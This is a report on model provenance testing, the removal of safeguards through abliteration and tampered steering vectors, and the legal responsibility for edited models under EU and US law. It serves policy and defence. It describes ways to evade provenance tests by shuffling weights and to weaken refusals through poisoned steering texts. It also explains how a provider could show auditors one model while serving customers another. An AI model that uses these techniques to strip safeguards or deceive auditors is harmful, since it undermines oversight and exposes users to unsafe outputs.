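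Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, replaced this kind of judgement with a statistical test. Separate training runs put a layer's units in different orders, which also makes unrelated models hard to merge, while fine-tuning leaves the order unchanged. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. From this it calculates a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent.

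Among 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight architecture, the researchers correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer's number format to represent. Such small p-values help when an inspector has many candidates to check. A threshold of 0.01 would produce about 100 false matches in 10,000 comparisons of unrelated models, but with p-values this small the inspector can set the threshold at one in a billion and still identify the related models.

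The test also recognised Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. It found no relation between two models that the team had trained on the same data from different random weights. It confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2 70B.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this first test by shuffling its units, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. Each unit in these models draws on two matrices, and anyone who reorders one has to reorder the other in the same way. The test matches one model's units to the other's, separately for each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated related pairs of models from unrelated ones, even after the team had retrained individual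 layers from scratch.

That is encouraging, but the test may still be possible to evade. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated identification methods once thought robust. They also point out that comparing weights can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, because the two models needn't share any weights.

### Testing descent from the outputs

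An inspector can often query a model but not see its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to a suspect model, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, and record the first token of each reply. The test declares a match only if the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control. For instance, if the suspect agreed with the suspected parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,100, chance could hardly explain the gap.

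The result depends heavily on the controls, because a coding model will resemble another coding model more than it resembles a general chatbot, whether or not they are related. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) was 55% on one collection of models and below 10% on a more varied one. With more prompts, the test found more true parents but was less precise, because a larger sample also picks up resemblances unrelated to descent. The researchers assume that nobody is deliberately disguising the model.

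Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, reran the test on 160 true parent-child pairs and 2,400 false ones. It identified 146 of the true pairs (91.25%), missed 14 and produced one false match, giving a precision of 99.32%. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million models, and comparing all of them with one parent would produce around 1,200 false matches at the rate of one in 2,400, though a single error is too few to estimate that rate well. The test is much better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to searching a whole platform.

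Weights, when available, are better evidence of a model's source than outputs are. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

### Parents, children and merges

These tests can show that two models are related but not which came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues solve this by adding a third model from the same family. The two-weight model from the discussion of task vectors, for example, started at (1.0, 2.0) and gave rise to variant A at (1.4, 2.0) and variant B at (1.0, 1.6). From the starting model, the directions to A and B are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.4), which have a cosine similarity of 0. From A, the directions to the starting model and B are (−0.4, 0) and (−0.4, −0.4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The parent is probably the model from which the directions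 to the others differ most. The method works only if the family is already known, and the researchers treated what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents a method for reconstructing whole family trees of models. The method measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models, since parents and children tend to be closest. To decide which of two models is the parent, it compares how many extreme values their weights contain, because these become rarer as fine-tuning specialises a model. It then searches for the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence. When tested on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developers had documented the true history, it got one link wrong.

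A family tree gives each model one parent, so it can't represent a merge. Li, Zeng and colleagues' method can place a merge of related models below their common ancestor, but it doesn't identify which models were merged. Casper and colleagues listed mixed parentage as an unsolved problem in the field.

Bin Adil and Aamir have partly solved the problem of tracing a merged model when its possible parents are known. Suppose a model has weights (1, 2), variant A changes them by (0.4, 0), and variant B changes them by (0, −0.4). If a merge of A and B has weights (1.1, 1.7), it differs from the original model by (0.1, −0.3). This equals 0.25 × (0.4, 0) + 0.75 × (0, −0.4), so the merge must be one quarter A and three quarters B. For real models, their tool samples about half a million weights of each type and finds the proportions that fit them most closely.

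Monarch-7B is a DARE-TIES merge of three models, in proportions that its creator published as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. A tool for tracing models to their sources estimated the proportions as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge, because two of the parents were nearly alike and DARE's random deletions had added a lot of noise. A more serious limit is that the tool can only divide a model among the candidates it is given. When another model's true parent was missing from the list, the tool attributed 44% of that model to a grandparent.

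*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that looks for several ancestors without requiring a fixed number. It compares the models' outputs and tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect model. If so, it moves the closest candidate to a list of ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. Given enough prompts, the list should include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. But the ancestors in the experiments formed a line of descent, such as a parent and a grandparent, so the results don't show that the method can find both parents of a merged model.

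| Study | What the inspector needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 210 pairs | Identified all 69 related pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Outputs | More than 600, up to 4 billion weights | 90–95% precision; found 80–90% of true parents |
| Li, Zeng and colleagues | Weights of three relatives | 176, in 16 families | Put parent and child in the right order 95.3% of the time |
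| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights of every model in the group | Groups of 105 image models | Got 83–100% of links right |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 13 derivatives and 107 unrelated pairs | Named all 13 parents; no false matches |
| Qiu and colleagues | Outputs | 455, up to 3 billion weights | Found both true ancestors among 50 candidates 96% of the time |

There were no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, which is good but limited evidence because the true error rate could still be nearly 3%. Accusing a company of copying a model should require a stricter test.

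### Fingerprints and watermarks

The methods described so far rely on traces that training leaves by accident. *SELF* (2025) calculates a fingerprint from such traces in the weights, and the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning had badly damaged Llama 2's performance. A developer can also plant a fingerprint on purpose, often by training the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later try it on a suspect model, even through an API.

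Other developers hide a watermark in the weights as a faint pattern of added noise. Averaging a marked model equally with an unmarked one halves the pattern's strength, but averaging two models fine-tuned from the same marked base preserves it, apart from any weakening caused by the fine-tuning. The developer of a base model is therefore better able to trace merges than the developer of a single fine-tuned model.

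Some text watermarks depend on how the software picks each word. Casper and colleagues note that users can turn these off, and that even watermarks meant to last can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or the deletion of some weights.

Studies disagree about how well planted fingerprints last. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging a fingerprinted Llama 2 with a mathematics model quickly erased two older fingerprints, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain&Hash, while its own fingerprint stayed near 100% detectable. Fine-tuning also erased Chain&Hash and made Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable. But *DNF* (2026) found that Instructional Fingerprinting was still 100% detectable after fine-tuning and held up well in merges. *DNF* fine-tuned on fewer examples, 5,000 from each of two datasets compared with as many as 52,000 in *KinGuard*, which may explain part of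 the difference.

*ForgetMark* (2026) found Instructional Fingerprinting partly resistant to merging, a result between the previous two. Its own method marks a model by making it forget selected information, and the mark survives merging well but fades as further fine-tuning restores that information. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived both compression and fine-tuning. Each of these papers tests its new fingerprint against attacks chosen by the fingerprint's designers, so outsiders should repeat the tests before a court or hosting platform relies on any of these fingerprints.

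Abliteration would probably leave most fingerprints in place, since it changes the weights so little. A fingerprint would therefore help a developer recognise its model, but not determine whether the refusals had been removed.

### Whether a hosted model is the one an auditor tested

A company can publish the audit of one model and serve another, perhaps a compressed version that costs less to run. A test of whether the served model is derived from the audited one can't rule this out, because an edited copy would also pass. The auditor needs to know whether the two models are identical.

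With an open-weight model, an auditor can send identical prompts to the published model and to a service offering it, then test whether the replies differ by more than chance. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin ran this test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models for their 2024 paper *Model Equality Testing*. Replies from 11 of the services differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Compression or different software could explain the differences, so they don't prove dishonesty.

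If an edit changes the reply to 1% of prompts, 300 random prompts have about a 95% chance of including at least one that shows the change (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But abliteration may change very few replies to everyday questions, so an auditor looking for it should include requests that the original model refuses.

Outsiders can't do the same with a closed model because they have no reference copy, but its developer has other options. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests of whether another model, or a piece of text, is independent of the developer's own model, using traces of the order in which that model saw its training documents. The tests require the training data, which developers may not want to disclose. They are also expensive because they need either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models. A positive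 result shows only that the suspect is related to the developer's model, so an edited copy could still be mistaken for the original.

A company can recognise the auditor's account and send requests from that account to the audited model while giving everyone else a different one, and no test through an API can prevent this. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts, or they can ask to inspect the servers.

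### Steering files

A company can run the weights an auditor approved and still get different behaviour by adding a steering vector, which is stored outside the weights file. People share these vectors, along with the example texts used to calculate them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a contributor can tamper with the texts so that the vector has its advertised effect, such as changing a reply's format, but also weakens the model's refusals.

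Checking the weights can't reveal a problem in the texts used to calculate the vector, and those texts look ordinary to a reader. A certificate for the vector doesn't help much either, because it can prove only that someone calculated the vector correctly from the texts supplied.

Removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction undid about 82% of the added harm without affecting the advertised behaviour. In the study by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, the same remedy reduced the side effects of ordinary steering vectors much less. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast makes sense because a saboteur who targets the refusal direction does most of the damage through that overlap. A useful record of a steered model would therefore have to include the vector, its strength and the layer where the software adds it, as well as the hash of the weights.

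### Model cards and declared lineage

Most information about a model's ancestry comes from whoever uploaded it. Hugging Face has a field for naming the base model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of the models there lacked information about their heritage. Some claims are also false. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the developers of Llama3-V had largely copied it from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

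Even an honest answer about a model's source can leave out the models that supplied its training data or feedback, which Chae and colleagues call "hidden heritage". A model may have learned how to refuse from one of them, and comparing weights wouldn't reveal the connection. Casper and colleagues reviewed reports from ten large developers and found no mention of provenance techniques in any of them.

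Cryptographic proofs of training could eventually replace some of this trust by letting a developer prove how it trained a model, for example that it didn't use a particular kind of data. Casper and colleagues write that producing such a proof for a large training run currently takes far too much computing.

A declared parent is still useful because it gives the host one specific claim to check. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes without a GPU. At that speed, seven ordinary computers could check 5,000 uploads a day against their declared parents. Larger models would take longer, but a platform could probably afford the checks. Mapping every relationship on Hugging Face without such declarations would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues.

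A host that finds a contradiction should ask the uploader about it before acting. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, so their tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from a particular model, and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

Even a certain match would identify only the models from which the edited model was derived. Two people who independently run the same abliteration program on the same model with the same settings could produce identical files. To find out who made an edit, an investigator needs records from outside the weights, such as details of the account that uploaded them.

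## Who is legally responsible for an edited model

Someone who edits a model is legally responsible for it only if a law or licence gives them a duty, even when investigators can identify them. In the EU, the AI Act places duties on companies before any harm occurs, and product liability rules let people claim compensation afterwards. In the United States, most claims would rest on ordinary state injury law, although California and New York have also passed statutes for the largest developers. Licences can add private obligations in either place.

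### When an editor becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties concerning models on the providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, they must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

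The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier, someone who changes another provider's model, becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July 2025 under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

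Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a fallback threshold. It is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

The guidelines include a formula for working out compute from hardware:

FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved

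Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 took 2,200 GPU-hours, or 7.92 million GPU-seconds. If each GPU ran constantly at a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total would be about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The true figure must be lower, because no GPU runs at its peak all the time and the guidelines exclude compute spent on evaluation.

Averaging two models the size of GLM-5.2 takes two multiplications and one addition for each of 753 billion weights, or about 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP in total. The table compares these edits with the higher fallback.

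| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging two 753-billion-weight models | 2.3 × 10¹² | Less than a trillionth |
| 600 GPU-hours, an experienced team's edit | At most 2.2 × 10²¹ | 0.06% |
| 2,200 GPU-hours, Anthropic's edit | At most 7.9 × 10²¹ | 0.24% |
| 926,000 GPU-hours | At most 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

Anthropic's edit is therefore about 420 times too small to meet the test, and it would fall short of even the lower fallback threshold. Reaching the higher fallback threshold would cost about $1.9 million in computing at $2 per GPU-hour.

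Merged models are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the weights that went into a merged model counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP systemic-risk threshold, but it is unclear whether a shared ancestor counts once or twice. Suppose two models are light fine-tunes of an ancestor that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their merge stays below the threshold if the ancestor counts once, but reaches 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds it if the ancestor counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense, because only one large training run took place. The guidelines also don't make clear whether the second parent's compute counts towards the one-third test. If it did, almost anyone who merged two models of similar size would become a provider.

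### Whether a small edit can still count

Abliteration hardly changes a model's generality or capabilities, but it can change the risk the model poses. The one-third test is only indicative, and the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that a change could count as significant for reasons other than compute. So the Commission could in principle treat someone who removes a model's refusals as a provider, although Orrick doesn't discuss that case.

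The European Commission's published answers to common questions apply the test more strictly. Under them, a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the change uses more than a third of the original compute. An editor who relied on that answer could fairly object to a later fine. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

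The Commission's reasoning also seems to support leaving responsibility for small edits with the original provider. It justifies new duties for large modifications partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such modifications will change systemic risk. Removing refusals is about the most foreseeable change to an open-weight model, so a provider whose model poses systemic risk should include that change in its risk assessment. The Commission also doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk category, so removing them doesn't undermine the original classification.

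A compute threshold is practical because editors can work out whether they will reach it before they start, without running evaluations, and regulators can check the answer against computing bills. It also protects small developers. Without it, a student who fine-tuned a large model to write recipes and accidentally weakened its refusals might face the duties of a frontier laboratory. The Commission made the threshold relative because applying the same training data to a larger model takes more compute, and it expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present. But compute measures how much work went into a change, so it is a reasonable proxy for new abilities and a poor one for lost safeguards.

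In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider testing the model's behaviour instead. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, which doesn't necessarily share their views. Their preferred method scores both versions of a model on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences. If the original scores (3, 4, 3, 5) and the edited version scores (3, 4, 4, 5), the distance is 1. If a later edit raises the same capability by another point, the distance from the original becomes 2, so small edits can add up to a large change.

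This measure would miss an abliteration that left capabilities unchanged, because the distance would be zero however many refusals the model had lost. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave a measure of propensities to future work. Their other method compares the two models' answers question by question and gives a score of 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected of independent models. A regulator could adapt this method to look for changes in a particular area, such as answers to dangerous requests.

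Pacchiardi and colleagues correctly list activation steering among techniques that don't directly modify the underlying model, but steering still changes behaviour. Even a behavioural test would miss it if regulators applied the test only to models, so any such test should also cover the software that runs with the weights.

Treating everyone who abliterates a model as a full provider would also be a poor remedy. For an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier who becomes a provider only has to document the modification and any new training data. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier also takes on heavier duties, including securing the model, which achieves little when anyone can already download the weights. A narrower duty to disclose that an edit has removed safeguards would be easier to carry out and more useful to whoever uses or modifies the model next.

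### Who carries the duties below the threshold

Neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must keep a model's documentation accurate after someone other than the original provider makes a small modification. Orrick infers that the original provider must. It draws a possible exception from the EU's general guide to product rules, for cases where the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. Many people publish abliterated models from their own accounts, but the Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist may fall outside the Act.

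The original provider may never learn about an edit, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report back. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to demand reports, audit rights and compensation for any fines a modifier causes. Such terms could stop a licence from counting as open-source under the Act, and the provider would then lose an exemption from some documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. Providers of models with systemic risk have the most reason to restrict editing, and they wouldn't lose this exemption by doing so because they don't qualify for it anyway.

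Successive edits by different people can also exceed a third of the original training compute without any one person reaching that threshold. For example, if four people each use a tenth, the total is 40%. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't settle whether successive changes by even a single modifier are added together, and it advises companies to keep a running total.

The rules for high-risk AI systems could apply to a cheap edit because they don't depend on how much compute the edit used. A system is the finished application built around a model, and the Act lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it adapts a general-purpose system for such a use or substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. In June 2026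 the Commission was still preparing guidance on what counts as substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidance should cover changes to safeguards, such as replacing a system's guardrails.

### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, but that would do little about copies people already have.

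The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its procedure for imposing fines is still developing. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes proposed rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fining a provider, up to a total of ten years.

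EU governments gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028 (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). National enforcement may lag, since only eight member states had named their contact points for market surveillance by March 2026.

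From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual content without the consent of the person shown. The ban could matter more to some editors than the rules on providers, because it concerns what a system does and has no compute threshold. Someone who removes an image model's safeguards and offers a service for producing such material can't defend it by arguing that the edit used little compute.

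### EU product liability

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

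Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer too. If product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
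- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the level of risk.

This test does not depend on how much compute the edit used, so a company that sells access to an abliterated model could be its manufacturer for liability purposes even though the edit was far too small to make the company a provider under the AI Act. If the original developer had tested an abliterated copy before release, however, the editor might use the condition about foresight to argue that the developer foresaw the change and that the modification was therefore not substantial. Courts should be slow to accept this argument because it would penalise developers for careful testing, but the wording does not rule it out.

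The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an edited model without charge would normally be exempt. Under the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, putting such software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as placing it on the market. But if a manufacturer builds the software into a commercial product, the recitals allow an injured customer to hold that manufacturer liable for defects in it. A business that deploys the hobbyist's model therefore takes on the liability risk.

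The exclusion is less certain to apply to a company such as Z.ai, which gives away a model's weights but also sells access to the same model. A court could decide that the free release is part of that business.

The directive also limits who can claim and for what. Individuals can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they never use for work. Companies can't claim, so if a criminal used an edited model to lock a manufacturer's computers, the directive wouldn't cover the manufacturer's losses. Even an individual victim of hacking would have to argue that a model is defective when it does what its user asked. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but abandoned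 it in 2025.

### Injury law in the United States

A person injured by an edited model in the United States would usually sue under state law. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant should take a precaution if

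cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose testing an abliterated copy costs a developer $4,400 and would reduce the chance of a $10 million injury by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is $10,000, so skipping the test looks careless. In practice nobody knows the probability, and a test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result.

Product liability can apply even to a careful seller, but the claimant has to show that the product was defective. Strict product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. Whether AI software counts as a product is still disputed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death.

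In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the factory had substantially altered the machine after the sale and the alteration had caused the injury. The court reasoned that manufacturers don't have to design safety features that nobody can circumvent.

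The same court limited that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard. It held that a manufacturer that can foresee people removing a safety feature may still have to warn about the danger of doing so. In an earlier forklift case, it had also let a claim proceed where the manufacturer had deliberately made the product usable without its guard.

If someone abliterated an open-weight model and a third person was hurt, the model's developer could rely on *Robinson* by analogy. The claimant could reply that the developer published the weights so that people could change them, and could foresee this change. Some other states give foreseeability more weight than New York does. A duty to warn would help little here, because the editor already knows the danger and a stranger harmed by the model would never see the warning.

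A hosting platform would probably invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability as the publisher of other people's content. It is unsettled whether model weights count as content under that law. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. As introduced, it would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system much like a developer.

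### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, which it defines as those who have used or intend to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. That is about 28 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. The total includes compute the developer uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications to an existing model. Because the definition refers to the developer's own compute, the most natural reading leaves out someone who downloads a finished model and edits it with little compute.

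The duties therefore stay with the original developer. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and it must report on its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Publishing weights counts as a release, because the statute defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. The law sets no compute threshold for what counts as "substantially modified". Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so SB 53 gives an injured person no claim for damages.

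The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed at the signing brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. It also focuses on the largest developers, so it is unlikely to apply to a person who abliterates a downloaded model.

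An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered cheap edits explicitly. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause catastrophic harm. Derivatives included copies modified without fine-tuning and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill would have closed the gap in responsibility between the original developer and the small editor, but only by holding developers responsible for changes they couldn't prevent.

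### What licences permit

A licence can forbid an edit that no statute mentions. Google's terms for Gemma 2 let people distribute derivatives, but the accompanying policy prohibits attempts to circumvent safety filters. Young therefore kept five abliterated Gemma 2 models private. He published edited versions of Gemma 4 because Google had released that model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. He added his own use restrictions to them, but acknowledged that a licence "is not a technical control".

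Chae and colleagues explain that a licence banning particular uses doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which forbids discrimination between fields of use. The Commission's guidelines, however, allow proportionate safety terms in a licence that otherwise grants the necessary freedoms. A developer's licence could therefore qualify as open-source under the AI Act but not under the Initiative's definition.

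It is uncertain how strongly any licence binds somewho edits a model. Copyright protects human authorship, and courts may decide that weights produced by a training run don't qualify. The licence would then work only as a contract, and someone who got the weights from a third party might never have agreed to it. Chae and colleagues add that what counts as a derivative is less clear for models than for program code. It could include models trained on another model's outputs.

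Merging models can combine conflicting licence terms. Someone who merges an Apache-licensed model with a model under Gemma 2's terms can probably satisfy both licences by passing on the Gemma restrictions and the Apache notices. But if one parent's licence forbids commercial use and the other's requires every derivative to allow it, no licence for the merged model can satisfy both. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists other incompatibilities between a model's licence and its derivative's, including a derivative licence that omits use restrictions the original licence requires.

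### How restrictions disappear

Edits preserve most of a model's abilities but not its licence terms. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories as they stood in October 2025. It traces 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging, compression and other changes.

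The share of descendants that still showed such a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share remaining ≈ 0.5^(steps / 1.31)

By this formula, 59% of models still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues stress that a legal obligation may persist even when nobody can find it in the published files.

In the same study, the public record was complete enough to determine which restrictions applied for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of those seven steps away. Missing licences caused much of the problem. Even if a model had a clear licence, its restrictions could be uncertain because one of its ancestors had none.

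Models merged from parents with conflicting terms had a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The difference persisted after Xu and colleagues matched similar merges, although the matched groups still differed in age. Both rates are low, so missing information is a bigger problem than merges that openly drop a restriction.

Some licence labels are unreliable. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that when derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from training data through models to applications. In 91,067 of them (39%), a dataset or model with an unknown licence was used to build a model or application with a definite one.

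Xu and colleagues simulated several remedies that a platform could impose. Having models automatically inherit their parents' terms made no difference to how far restrictions could be traced when the platform applied the rule to fewer than half of the unlabelled models. Many of these models had no ancestor with a clear licence. Requiring every model to have a definite licence, with restrictive terms as the default, worked better. At 75% enforcement, it extended the traceable range from seven steps to about 20 on average. This default completes the record but could make it inaccurate by attaching restrictions that no developer imposed.

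Simpler licences might also help. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that the Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a licence framework for AI models, in May 2026. It quotes Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, who thinks restrictive and unclear model licences create legal risks that genuine open-source licences don't.

### One edited model and four parties

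Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights in January 2027 under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards. A hobbyist in France abliterates it in 2,200 GPU-hours and uploads the result to a hosting site as a free download, wrongly labelled Apache 2.0. A German company builds a paid wellness app on the edited copy. The app recommends a dangerous dose of a supplement, which the original model would have refused to do, and a customer who takes that dose suffers liver damage.

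One third of the original training compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the hobbyist used less than a thousandth of that. The table shows how the EU rules and the licence would probably apply.

| Party | AI Act | Product liability | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk; should have assessed the removal of refusals | Can argue that the defect arose after release | Could sue the hobbyist |
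| Editor | Well below the compute test, and perhaps outside the Act as a non-commercial supplier | Probably outside the directive for the same reason | In breach, if the licence binds |
| Host | Not the model's provider, since the guidelines give that role to the developer who uploads a model | Unlikely to be liable for a free download | Can remove the file under its own terms |
| Deployer | Provider of the app | Liable as the app's manufacturer, including for the free model inside it | Relied on a false label |

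The customer's best claim is against the German company, which chose the edited model, sold the app and could have tested it. She can't enforce the licence because she wasn't a party to it. The company could try to recover its costs from the hobbyist, but he probably has little money. If regulators classed the app as a medical device, the company might also face the high-risk rules once they apply.

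In New York, she would again have the strongest case against the company that sold the app. The developer would rely on *Robinson*, and she would answer with *Liriano* and the argument that the developer invited modification. She could also sue the hobbyist for negligence, since he deliberately removed a safeguard, but she would have to show that he owed her a duty and that his edit caused her injury. The host would argue that Section 230 protects it.

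Suppose an extortionist downloads the same edited model and uses it to shut down a factory. No app or deployer is involved, and the factory's owner can't claim under the EU directive. The extortionist is liable under ordinary criminal and civil law, but the owner can recover from him only if he is found. To recover from anyone else, the owner would have to persuade a court that the developer, editor or host was negligent in making the attack possible. The developer has the most money, but it could argue that the editor and the extortionist each acted deliberately between its release of the model and the harm.

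## Controls at release and on hosting platforms, and the misuse seen so far

A lawsuit comes after the harm and may recover nothing, as with the extortionist and the factory. Developers and hosting platforms can act earlier, because developers choose how to release a model and platforms choose which edited copies to distribute.

### From hosted access to full download

A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights, or share the weights with a few organisations before releasing them to everyone. The developer loses some control with each step towards letting anyone download the weights.

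| Release option | Who has the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for everyone | The developer | Filter, monitor, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model |
| Hosted access for vetted users | The developer | All of the above, knowing who each user is |
| Controlled download | Approved organisations | Turn away new applicants and enforce a contract, but not watch private use |
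| Full download | Anyone | Publish a warning or a better version, but not withdraw the old one |

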